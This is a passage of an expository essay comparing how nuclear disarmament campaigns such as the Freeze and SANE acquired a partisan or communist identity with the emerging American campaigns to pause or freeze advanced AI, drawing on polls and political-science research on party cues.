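# Party politics in anti-nuclear campaigns and in concern about AI

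## The campaigns and what it means for a cause to belong to a party

Campaigns against nuclear weapons have come in waves since the mid-1950s. Campaigns to halt or slow the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems date from about 2023. Campaigners in both ask governments to stop the building of something they believe could kill a large part of humanity, and they have had to decide whether to seek support from every political party or work through one.

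The nuclear campaigns came to look like left-wing causes. The best-known case in the United States is the Freeze, an early 1980s campaign for a mutual, verifiable halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Democrats put it in their 1984 presidential platform and then lost to Ronald Reagan, who had spent two years attacking it. Concern about AI looks less partisan so far. In a June 2025 survey of Americans by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025).

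Like AI campaigners, the Freeze had broad public support. The historian Wittner notes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that an average of 72 percent of Americans favoured it in five polls from 1983. Neither American party had the loyalty of anything like that share of the public, so a good many Republicans must have been in favour. The Freeze therefore had cross-partisan support among voters, yet it still went through partisan coding, the process by which the public comes to see a cause as belonging to one party or one side of politics. Pew found cross-partisan concern about AI, which is worry about an issue among large shares of voters in opposing parties, whether or not their leaders cooperate.

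### Three campaigns

Ban the Bomb is a common name for the campaigns of the 1950s and early 1960s against nuclear tests and weapons. In March 1954 an American hydrogen-bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, and tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against the bomb. Gensuikyo, the Japan Council against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs, grew out of the petition drive in 1955. American campaigners founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, in 1957, and concentrated on ending nuclear tests. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which started in Britain early in 1958, soon went further and called for unilateral disarmament, meaning that Britain should give up its own nuclear weapons without waiting for other states to do the same. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a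 treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Much of the public's alarm had been about fallout, and the campaigns shrank.

The Freeze started with Randall Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which came out in April 1980. Forsberg, a defence researcher, had been telling peace groups that they needed a common and attainable goal. Several were already promoting a halt to American production and deployment of nuclear weapons alone. In December 1979 she told a meeting of activists that the great majority of Americans would agree with them if the halt also bound the Soviet Union. She had judged the public well. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reports a New York Times/CBS poll in which 72 percent supported freezing both countries' arsenals at their present levels, but only 30 percent would support a freeze that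 gave the Soviets an advantage.

Forsberg and a fellow activist drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984 that would start with peace organisations, move on to major interest groups, then run a public education campaign, and enter electoral politics only at the end. Enthusiasts in western Massachusetts ignored this sequence and won a ballot question on the freeze in November 1980. In June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York. That autumn, ten states voted on freeze questions and nine approved them. Wittner writes that the state and local referendums together covered about a third of the American electorate. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Republican-majority Senate defeated a similar one. News coverage then declined, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE.

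An AI pause is a halt or slowdown in developing the most capable AI systems, whether by one country or by agreement among several. The demand first got wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop. That same year, two people came to Pause AI UK's first demonstration, outside Google DeepMind's London office. In September 2026, tens of thousands joined the campaign within days, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of human extinction, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Hundreds marched in London that November, according to *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, a report by the Turkish news agency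 Anadolu.

American campaigners have taken up the older campaign's word, "freeze". Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded a group called Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026 and held a "Freeze AI Now" walkout on 20 October. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports rallies across 50 cities and campuses, but only about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. No protest over AI has yet been large enough to fill Central Park. Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (2026) describes a suit by four other campaign groups, all nonprofits, against companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

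These people's demands are less uniform than Forsberg's. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition from popular online video creators, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which ordinarily means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. The bill's definition also covers systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. According to Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill makes international agreements a goal of American policy, but the American pause would not wait for them. In this respect it differs from the Freeze, which asked nothing of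 the United States that it did not also ask of the Soviet Union.

### Four meanings of "partisan"

People who call a campaign partisan can mean different things. They may mean that its activists come from one side of politics, that voters of only one party like the cause, or that one party's leaders have adopted the demand. They may also be repeating how opponents describe the cause, and that description can persist even if it is inaccurate.

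The Freeze in 1982 shows how much the politics of a campaign's activists, voters and sponsors can differ. Its activists leaned left. Randy Kehler, its first national coordinator, had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War, and the organisers were worried enough about appearances to turn down East Coast peace groups' offers to host the campaign and set up their headquarters in St. Louis. Its voters were mixed, and the Massachusetts question of 1980 had won in districts that Reagan carried on the same day. (Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, gives the result as 59 percent of voters, and Wittner as 59 of the 62 towns that voted. Both can be true, but one of them may have confused the two figures.) Its chief sponsors in the Senate were Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican. In November, Reagan told a press conference that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate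 the campaign.

Leaders can adopt the name of a demand without its content, so judging whether they have adopted the demand itself takes care. In August 1982 the House rejected a resolution for an immediate negotiated freeze and voted instead for a freeze that would come after both countries had sharply reduced their strategic forces to equal levels. Reagan had endorsed a similar proposal, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing (1982). A list of politicians "for a freeze" that summer could therefore have included Reagan, the campaign's most powerful opponent.

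The AI campaigns are already uneven in the same way. The partners listed on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page include the Sunrise Movement (young climate activists), the Women's March and Blue Future, all progressive groups. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, has a broader set of endorsers, including Progressive Democrats of America, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies. Signing a statement takes less effort than organising a walkout, so the longer list may be a poor guide to who would turn up to demand a pause.

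Two of the most prominent national politicians sponsoring a pause are on the left. Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Freeze itself is now disputed too. Lovely recommended it as a model in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*. Two months later, Rothman's *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2026) discussed the comparison in the conservative *National Review* and cited the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the Freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity." Two articles are not much evidence, but they are what we would expect to see if the cause were starting to become partisan.

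### Measuring the gap, and why it isn't enough

Of these four things, the views of each party's voters are the easiest to measure. The party gap is the percentage of Democrats giving an answer minus the percentage of Republicans giving it. For Pew's question about concern in 2025 that is:

51 − 50 = +1

Pew counts independents who lean toward a party along with its members. A plus sign means Democrats gave the answer more often, and a minus sign means Republicans did. A one-point difference in a survey of 5,023 adults is too small to distinguish from chance. In 2023 the gap on the same question was −13, meaning Republicans were more worried then.

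Cross-partisan concern requires a high level of concern in both parties, as well as a small gap between them. Only about one in ten people in each party told Pew that they were more excited than concerned about AI. That gap is also close to zero, but too few people in either party are excited for it to show bipartisan enthusiasm.

The gap also depends heavily on the question. In a separate Pew survey in March 2025, 36 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, a party gap of −18 points. For the European Union, the gap was about +21. Trump had returned to the White House two months before, and part of the difference probably reflects whom people trusted to regulate, which can vary even among people who share a worry about AI.

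An issue's effect on an election also depends on its salience, which is how much it weighs in a person's vote, as distinct from which side the person takes. A referendum covers one issue, so a person who mildly favours a freeze can vote for it without giving up anything else. A candidate also has positions on taxes, abortion, crime and other issues, which may outweigh that mild preference. In 1984, Reagan won about 59 percent of the vote. If support for the Freeze among voters was still at the 72 percent of the previous year's polls, the two groups add up to 131 percent, so at least roughly three voters in ten must have favoured the Freeze and voted for Reagan, who was blocking it.

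A large majority in a poll can therefore fail to sway a politician. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent of American adults held that view in the autumn of 2026, and that few thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. About eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), written for the organisation that ran the poll. These figures don't measure how many people would abandon a candidate over AI, which is harder to poll.

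### Why American rules reward support in both parties

In Britain, a party with a solid majority in the House of Commons can usually pass its programme on its own. American rules make this much harder for a majority party.

Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate before they can reach a final vote. No party has held 60 seats since early 2010. A special procedure lets some budget bills pass with a simple majority, but its rules restrict it to taxing and spending, so a ban on training AI systems would be hard to include. A party with 53 senators who all vote together still needs seven votes from the other side.

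The president can then veto what Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody votes. This matters for an AI pause because the current president opposes slowing down. The Sanders and Casar bill already faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Even if Democrats held 55 Senate seats and all voted for the bill, they would need 12 Republicans to defy a president of their own party to override a veto.

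The Senate can approve a treaty only with the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. In September 1963 it approved the test ban treaty by 80 votes to 19. Only 55 of the 80 were Democrats, and the treaty needed 66 votes, so it would have failed without Republican support. In 1999 a Democratic president asked the Senate to approve a treaty that extended the ban to underground tests. Four Republicans voted for it, and it lost 48 to 51. Campaigners who want a binding agreement with China on AI would need the same two-thirds majority if the agreement were a treaty. A president can also make an executive agreement, which does not need two-thirds of the Senate, but a later president can usually abandon it without the Senate's approval.

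The last reason is that power changes hands. A worthwhile pause might need to last for years, and Americans elect a new House every two years and a president every four. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A law is harder to undo, because its opponents need to get a repeal through the same Senate and past the same veto. But somebody has to enforce it, and under the Sanders and Casar bill that would be a new cabinet department, which would write the safety rules and decide which systems could go ahead. Its head would answer to whoever had won the last presidential election.

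## How voters take positions from their party

A bill that needs votes from both parties is harder to pass once supporting it identifies a politician with one of them. Most political scientists who study how issues become partisan start with party leaders. Most voters don't have time to work out a position on every question, so they adopt the positions of politicians they trust. A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that tells its supporters what position to take. It can be a speech, a vote in Congress or a line in a news report such as "Republicans oppose the bill".

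An issue with no party divide usually acquires one in four steps:

1. Leaders of the two parties take opposing positions in public.
2. Voters who follow politics closely notice who stands where.
3. Those voters accept the arguments of their own side and discount the other side's.
4. The argument gets loud enough to reach people who pay less attention, and the party gap grows.

Voters don't have to disagree at the start for this to happen.

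### The receive-accept-sample model

John Zaller set out the best-known version of this theory in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In his model, people receive a message and may then accept it. When a pollster later asks a question, they sample from the ideas they have accepted, answering from whichever come to mind. If the news has heavily covered one side's arguments, those arguments come to mind more often, so poll results can shift a lot without many people changing their minds.

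The first two stages multiply:

chance that a message moves someone = chance of receiving it × chance of accepting it after receiving it

People who pay more attention to politics receive more political messages, but they also know enough to recognise the ones that clash with their loyalties, and they reject more of those. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) extended this idea to two opposing streams of messages, which voters face when the parties disagree.

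Suppose Democratic leaders support a new law, Republican leaders oppose it, and there are two Democratic voters, one attentive to politics and one not. The voters' chances of receiving the leaders' messages can come from *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais 2005), a study of Canada's 1988 election. It found that 65 percent of the most politically aware third of voters knew where the parties stood on closer ties with the United States, compared with 30 percent of the least aware third. The chances of acceptance below are made-up round numbers.

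| | Attentive Democrat | Inattentive Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic message: receive × accept | 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52 | 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 |
| Republican message: receive × accept | 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.065 | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 |
| Difference | 0.455 | 0.09 |

Out of 1,000 attentive Democrats, 520 accept a reason to support the law and 65 accept a reason to oppose it. Out of 1,000 inattentive Democrats, the figures are 210 and 120. Republicans would show the opposite pattern, so the gap between the parties opens mainly among people who follow politics.

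If only Republican leaders speak up, however, inattentive Democrats are nearly twice as likely as attentive ones to move against the law (0.12 against 0.065). A Democrat who pays moderate attention is more likely to move than either, with a 50 percent chance of receiving the message and a 30 percent chance of accepting it if they receive it, or 0.15 overall. Early majorities for a new cause may include many people like this, who have heard one side but not yet their own party's answer.

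The evidence is stronger for the part of Zaller's model about receiving messages than for the part about accepting them. The main issue in the Canadian election of 1988 was a free trade agreement with the United States, which the Conservatives supported and the Liberals and New Democrats opposed. If Zaller was right, attentive voters who had heard the parties' messages should have followed their existing loyalties more than inattentive voters did. Dobrzynska and Blais found no such pattern. Among voters already inclined against the agreement, the estimated probability of supporting it fell over the campaign by 0.66 for the least aware and by 0.55 for the most aware. They suggest that in such a heated campaign, anyone who hears the messages can connect them to their own values. If so, public inattention keeps an issue from becoming partisan only while the issue is not heavily contested.

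### Changing the parties, and following them

Edward Carmines and James Stimson coined the term "issue evolution" for the longer process by which a new issue changes what the parties stand for. Their 1989 book, *Issue Evolution*, is about race. In 1962, University of Michigan researchers asked Americans which party was more likely to see that black people got fair treatment in jobs and housing. More than half saw no difference, and about as many named the Republicans as the Democrats. In 1964, a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats in Congress voted for the Civil Rights Act. But Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic president, signed it, and Barry Goldwater, his Republican opponent in that year's election, had voted against it. By late 1964, 60 percent named the Democrats and 7 percent the Republicans.

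The public's view of where the parties stood on race changed within two years, and it followed the presidential candidates more than the votes in Congress. Voters' own racial views took far longer to line up with their party's. In Carmines and Stimson's account, activists first had to join the party that matched their views, and younger voters had to replace older ones.

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz examined whether voters choose politicians for their policies or adopt the policies of politicians they already support. He used surveys that questioned the same people several times, so he could see whether their policy views or their choice of candidate changed first. In the 2000 campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. Voters who learned where the two men stood tended to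 keep their candidate and adopt his view. Lenz also found, as Zaller (2012) notes in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, that people gave these adopted opinions little weight when they voted.

Zaller thought this was a serious problem for his own book, which is about opinions of that kind. He also came to think he had overstated leaders' power, because they choose positions partly by guessing what voters will put up with. President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Kennedy acted on this belief, though polls at the time showed no such depth of commitment among voters.

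Zaller's other revision is more relevant to campaigners. He had credited experts with originating most party positions, but by 2012 he gave that role to interest groups and activists, who help choose a party's candidates and expect them to take up their cause. A campaign whose activists have influence in only one party could therefore bring about the first of the four steps itself, if it gets that party's leaders to adopt a demand and the other party's leaders then attack it.

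### Experiments with real leaders

A Republican who agrees with a Republican president may be following him, or may have joined the party because of its views. Researchers could use Donald Trump to distinguish the two because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues during his first presidential campaign. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) randomly divided 1,300 Americans into three groups. One group answered ordinary policy questions, one answered questions that said Trump supported the liberal position, and one answered questions that said he supported the conservative position. In the liberal version, for example, people read that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 before answering whether they did too (BYU News, *Does political party trump ideology?*).

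Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow Trump, whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. The result for this last group seems to conflict with the idea that attentive voters do most of the following, but an experiment shows everyone the cue, so even inattentive people receive it.

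Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, found that Republicans who cared about an issue were harder to move away from their party's usual side and easier to move further toward it. They first asked 978 people how much they cared about each of 20 issues. Weeks later they asked for people's positions, adding a line about Trump's view to a random selection of the questions, and scored answers from −1 for opposing the liberal position to +1 for supporting it. When the line said Trump took the liberal position, Republicans who did not care at all about an issue moved toward that position by 0.32, and those who cared very much moved by 0.22. When it said he took the conservative position, the shift toward that position was 0.06 among those who did not care at all (small enough to be chance) and 0.18 among those who cared very much. On a new issue neither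 party has a usual side, so it is hard to know which of these results would apply.

Barber and Pope acknowledge that they can't tell whether people were following the Republican Party or Trump himself. A shift that appears seconds after someone reads one sentence may also be lip service of the kind Lenz described. Experiments can also make party cues look weaker than they are. Slothuus points out in *Assessing the Influence of Political Parties on Public Opinion* that participants may already know where their party stands, in which case telling them again changes little.

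Danish politics provided a test outside survey experiments. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, surveyed the same Danes five times in 2010 and 2011. They asked about welfare cuts that no party had yet proposed, hoping that one would. First the governing Liberal Party and its ally the Danish People's Party backed cutting the period of unemployment benefit from four years to two. Then, in his New Year's speech, the Liberal prime minister proposed abolishing a popular early retirement scheme.

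Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow* gives average support on a scale from 0 to 1. Among voters of the parties that changed position, support rose from 0.57 to 0.71 for the benefit cut and from 0.69 to 0.87 for ending early retirement. Support among other parties' voters did not change. The researchers followed the same individuals over time, so people switching parties could not have produced the rise.

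This is stronger evidence than one sentence in a questionnaire, but the average supporter was on the favourable half of the scale both times, though Slothuus and Bisgaard report that some people went from opposing the cuts to supporting them. The parties also gave reasons, at a time of large public deficits, and Slothuus suspects that voters were learning about the issue rather than following blindly. In another experiment, reported in *Party over Pocketbook*, Slothuus and Bisgaard found that party cues influenced even people with a personal stake in a policy, but did not turn them against their own interests.

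Voters may also give less weight to their party's position if they distrust the reason for it. In three experiments in Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, people who learned that lobbyists and donors had influenced their party's position followed the party significantly less. This could help campaigners against AI companies, which have become large political donors.

### How climate change became a party issue

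American opinion on climate change went through all four steps. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican presidential candidate, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In July 1997 senators of both parties voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. The party leaders took opposing positions soon afterwards. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001, and Al Gore, the Democrat whom Bush had beaten, became the best-known campaigner on climate change.

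The polling company Gallup has long asked Americans whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The table gives the percentages who said they had.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | about 50 | about 50 | near 0 |
| 2008 | 76 | 42 | +34 |
| 2021 | 82 | 29 | +53 |

Democrats moved more at first. Their figure rose by about 26 points between 1997 and 2008, while the Republican figure fell by about eight. The larger Republican fall came later. A gap can open because one party's voters take up a cause and the other's don't, though people tend to describe climate polarisation as Republicans turning against the science.

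The share of Republicans who saw solid evidence that the earth was warming fell most steeply around a change of leaders. In Pew's polls, it was 62 percent in 2007, 49 percent in 2008 and 35 percent in 2009. The party's 2008 presidential candidate, John McCain, had sponsored bills to cap carbon emissions. By 2009 a Democrat was president and the House had passed a Democratic bill to cap emissions with only eight Republican votes. The share among Democrats fell too, from 86 percent in 2007 to 75 percent in 2009, so party cues were probably not the only cause. Perhaps the recession contributed. The gap between the parties still grew from 24 to 40 percentage points.

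Zaller provides evidence from a large 2008 survey of registered voters, in which the gap between the parties over government action on global warming was widest among the people who knew most about politics. Among the best-informed quarter, 63 percent of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq also wanted action on warming, compared with 11 percent of those who wanted to stay. It is hard to see why these two opinions would go together, except that the same politicians held both.

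This evidence is less conclusive than an experiment would be, because Republican voters had their own reasons to dislike taxes and regulation, and oil companies and conservative think tanks were campaigning throughout. Still, the climate figures are a reason not to read much into Pew's one-point party gap in concern about AI. The party gap on climate was about that size in 1997, nine years after climate became a prominent political issue.

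### Judging whoever is in office

A party gap can also appear without voters taking a position from a leader, because they often judge how things are going by whether their own party is in charge. In the week before the presidential election of November 2016, 16 percent of Republicans told Gallup that the economy was getting better. In the week after, 49 percent did, while the figure among Democrats fell from 61 to 46 percent. The economy can't have changed much in a fortnight, and Trump had not yet taken office.

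If voters are following their leaders on policy, the gap between the parties should survive a change of president, as the gap on climate did under both parties, but it should shrink or reverse if voters are judging the government. Anderson and Bishop reported that early in Trump's second term, Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI more than Democrats did, which looks like a judgement of the government. Republicans had also been more concerned about AI than Democrats in 2023, under Biden, and the disappearance of that difference may have the same cause.

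*Ad Machina* describes an experiment on this effect. In the summer of 2024, the researchers asked roughly 2,500 Americans whether AI should take over setting the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Trump had appointed the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, and Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully describe him as the choice of either party's president. Support for handing the decision to AI was higher among people told that the other party's president had appointed him. Coming to see Powell as an opponent raised support by an estimated 45 percent or more. These people were partly choosing between AI and an official they had just learned to distrust.

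Following a party's cues and judging the government overlap. Bisgaard and Slothuus (2018), in *Partisan Elites as Culprits?*, found that party leaders' messages help create the gap between their supporters' views of the economy, so some of what looks like a judgement of the government is also a cue. The distinction still matters in practice for a pause on AI, because support for a bill that sets up a new AI regulator could fall among supporters of whichever party is out of power.

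### Issues that stayed undivided

If divisions among voters start with party leaders, issues on which the leaders agree should not divide voters. Slothuus gives the example of Denmark during the Covid pandemic, when parties across the spectrum agreed to the restrictions. According to Aarhus BSS, he credits this agreement with keeping public support high and divisions smaller than in the United States, where the parties fought over similar measures. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Denmark differs from the United States in many other ways, including how much people trust their government.

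In an American example closer to AI, a University of Maryland survey found that 77 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans favoured working for a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Overall support was 74 percent, down from 81 percent in 2024. Even in very Republican states, it was 71 percent. Respondents had considered arguments on both sides before they answered, but they had not been through a campaign in which their own party's leaders attacked the treaty.

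### Experiments on AI itself

Some opinions on AI already follow party lines. In a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues found that beliefs about AI's economic winners and losers tended to match people's politics (reported in Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more in favor than other voters of moderating what AI systems produce, for safety and to reduce bias. These correlations could arise because voters take cues from their party, or because their values led them to both the party and the opinion.

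DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether linking ChatGPT to the opposing party makes it less persuasive. In December 2025 and January 2026, they had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken economic belief with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of it. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever they would like less. Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, among those who did. The warned group also argued back more, trusted chatbots a little less and were less willing to see politicians use AI for information on policy. The warning's effect did not differ significantly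 between Democrats and Republicans.

Political messages about AI without a party label instead brought opposing camps closer together. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement about AI and automation that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Among those who read nothing, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People's views shifted most when the statement contradicted what they already believed.

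Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces polarisation, and they suggest this may be why politicians had mostly avoided the subject. But their statements came from fictitious speakers with no party. In Zaller's model, people resist a message when they can tell that it comes from the other side, which these readers could not do. The same statements from Trump or a leading Democrat might have increased polarisation. The optimistic and balanced statements also reduced the share of people willing to sign a petition on AI by about three percentage points, a problem for campaigners who hope that more political talk about AI will bring recruits. About 43 percent of all respondents said they would sign, and roughly 3 percent did.

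In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) used the party names to test whether a candidate's position on AI can change how people vote. They wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, a group that has campaigned for states to remain free to regulate AI. Each of their nearly 6,200 respondents considered a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position, such as making AI companies liable for harm to children. Trump voters said they would be more likely to vote for a Republican who took that position, and people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 said the same of a Democrat. Toscano and Stone advise caution about such statements of how people will vote. Their question also left out Trump, who had recently ordered his officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI, so his voters never had to choose between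 him and the candidate.

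## Charges of communist influence against American campaigners

ChatGPT became less persuasive to Americans who read that it leaned toward the other party. Opponents of the anti-nuclear campaigns could use a more damaging association by telling the public that campaigners worked for the Soviet Union, or that communists had fooled them into helping it. Such charges can give a cause a political identity its members didn't choose, and they are harder to answer if they are partly true.

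### The Stockholm Appeal

The charges of communist influence were partly true. In March 1950 a committee of the communist-controlled World Peace Congress met in Stockholm and issued a petition to ban atomic weapons. In it, the committee declared that the first government to use them would be committing a crime against humanity. The organisers claimed hundreds of millions of signatures, including those of nearly all Soviet adults. Later that year the Soviet-backed World Peace Council took over the committee's work.

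The petition suited Soviet policy because the United States had far more atomic bombs. Glazer (1961) pointed out in *The Peace Movement in America* that a country behind in atomic weapons gains from a movement against them. He thought it was an accident that "all morality and sense" were on the same side.

The Peace Information Center in New York circulated the petition. In 1951 the Justice Department prosecuted five of its officers, including the historian W. E. B. Du Bois, for failing to register as foreign agents. The judge acquitted them because prosecutors had not shown that they were acting for a foreign organisation, but the suspicion lasted. Glazer writes that by 1956 the World Peace Council was getting the publicity, and that most Americans had never heard of the small pacifist groups that communists had never influenced. Anyone who then called for an end to nuclear tests was making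 a demand that Soviet-backed groups had already made.

### Senator Dodd and SANE

The founders of the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) were mostly pacifists and supporters of world government, and had no connection with the Stockholm petition. *Biggest peace rally in decade in New York* (Light, 1960) reports that SANE drew nearly 20,000 people to Madison Square Garden on 19 May 1960. A SANE pamphlet lists the speakers, who included Alf Landon, the Republican presidential candidate of 1936, and G. Mennen Williams, the Democratic governor of Michigan. Norman Thomas, a veteran Socialist, also spoke, and at one in the morning he led 5,000 people in prayer outside the United Nations. Glazer thought SANE briefly looked as if it might become "a really powerful force in American politics".

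Six days before the rally, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee questioned Henry Abrams, one of the organisers. The hearing, *Communist Infiltration in the Nuclear Test Ban Movement* (1960), concerned an allegation that communists had planned the rally. Abrams would not say whether he belonged to the Communist Party. Right after the rally, Thomas Dodd, a senator from Connecticut and the subcommittee's acting chairman, accused SANE of letting communists infiltrate it.

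SANE replied that it resented the intrusion and could enforce its own principles. But it then did much of what Dodd wanted. It suspended Abrams and later expelled him. New York's local groups, which had belonged to SANE only through a city committee, now had to apply to the national organisation for a charter. Under the charter, people were unwelcome as members if "party discipline or political allegiance" kept them from judging totalitarian countries by the standards they applied to others.

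Glazer counted about 25 of perhaps 50 New York groups that had refused to apply or were about to refuse, and some of them formed a rival organisation. Three people resigned from SANE's national boards and list of sponsors, including Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and probably the best-known scientist in the campaign against testing. Glazer considered the loss of young people and radical pacifists more serious, because they supplied much of the movement's energy.

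Pauling had a separate dispute with Dodd over a petition against nuclear tests, which Pauling had organised and thousands of scientists had signed. Dodd wanted the original signatures and the letters that had come with them. Pauling refused to hand over the letters, saying that the people who had helped him could suffer reprisals. Dodd (1960), in *The Case of Dr. Pauling*, called this fear "preposterous". He accepted that most signers had acted in good faith, and said he was investigating only whether communists had helped to organise the petition and whether Soviet propaganda had used it. He argued that a petition is a public act, so nobody who organises one has a right to secrecy.

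Dodd also conceded that Pauling's view of testing was, "in some measure, the position of the administration", which was Republican. Dodd was a Democrat, and so were James Eastland, who chaired the full subcommittee, and Francis Walter, who chaired the House Un-American Activities Committee, the other main body in Congress that investigated communists. Americans who followed these inquiries could have learned that ending nuclear tests was a left-wing cause, but they had no reason to think of it as a Democratic one.

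### Was SANE right to exclude communists?

A. J. Muste, a leading pacifist, thought SANE had made a mistake, although he too opposed an alliance with communists. He believed a campaign could keep most of them away by stating its own position plainly, including its criticism of the Soviet Union. If a few joined anyway, he thought, they might change their minds among people who disagreed with them. He was particularly bitter that some SANE leaders had been willing to meet a member of Dodd's staff.

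Glazer, who was active in another peace group, defended the exclusions. He wrote that few party members had joined SANE and that they mattered little. He worried more about a larger number of people who habitually excused Soviet actions. They set a tone in some local groups that drove away anti-communists who wanted disarmament, and made politicians suspicious. He expected SANE to appeal to these anti-communists once the others had left. But he agreed with Muste that telling the truth about communism would keep its supporters out better than elaborate rules would.

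SANE's decision did not stop the accusations. Eastland's subcommittee raised them again in March 1961, and SANE's political director told The Harvard Crimson that the organisation had ended the New York groups' charters the previous November. The historian H. Stuart Hughes, one of SANE's sponsors, said that the senators wanted to discredit the whole peace movement "by linking it to communism".

According to a summary from the reference publisher EBSCO, a "confused response" to Dodd by Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chairman, undid much of the group's early success. Glazer gives other reasons for SANE's troubles. The United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing in 1958, so fallout seemed less urgent, and SANE's proposals for preventing nuclear war were vague. Many Americans also depended on military spending for their jobs. SANE lost half its groups in New York because of the crisis,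 but it is harder to say how large it would have become otherwise.

There is also a case for Cousins's decision not to defend Abrams, because President Kennedy might otherwise have been less willing to work with him. In 1962 and 1963 Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and then helped build public support for the test ban treaty.

### Women Strike for Peace

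Women Strike for Peace began with a one-day protest on 1 November 1961. Some 50,000 women in about sixty communities took part, according to Bush (2017), in *Bella Abzug and Women Strike for Peace*. The group had no membership, so it could not easily have expelled anybody. A statement it adopted in 1962, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, described its supporters as women of all "political persuasions".

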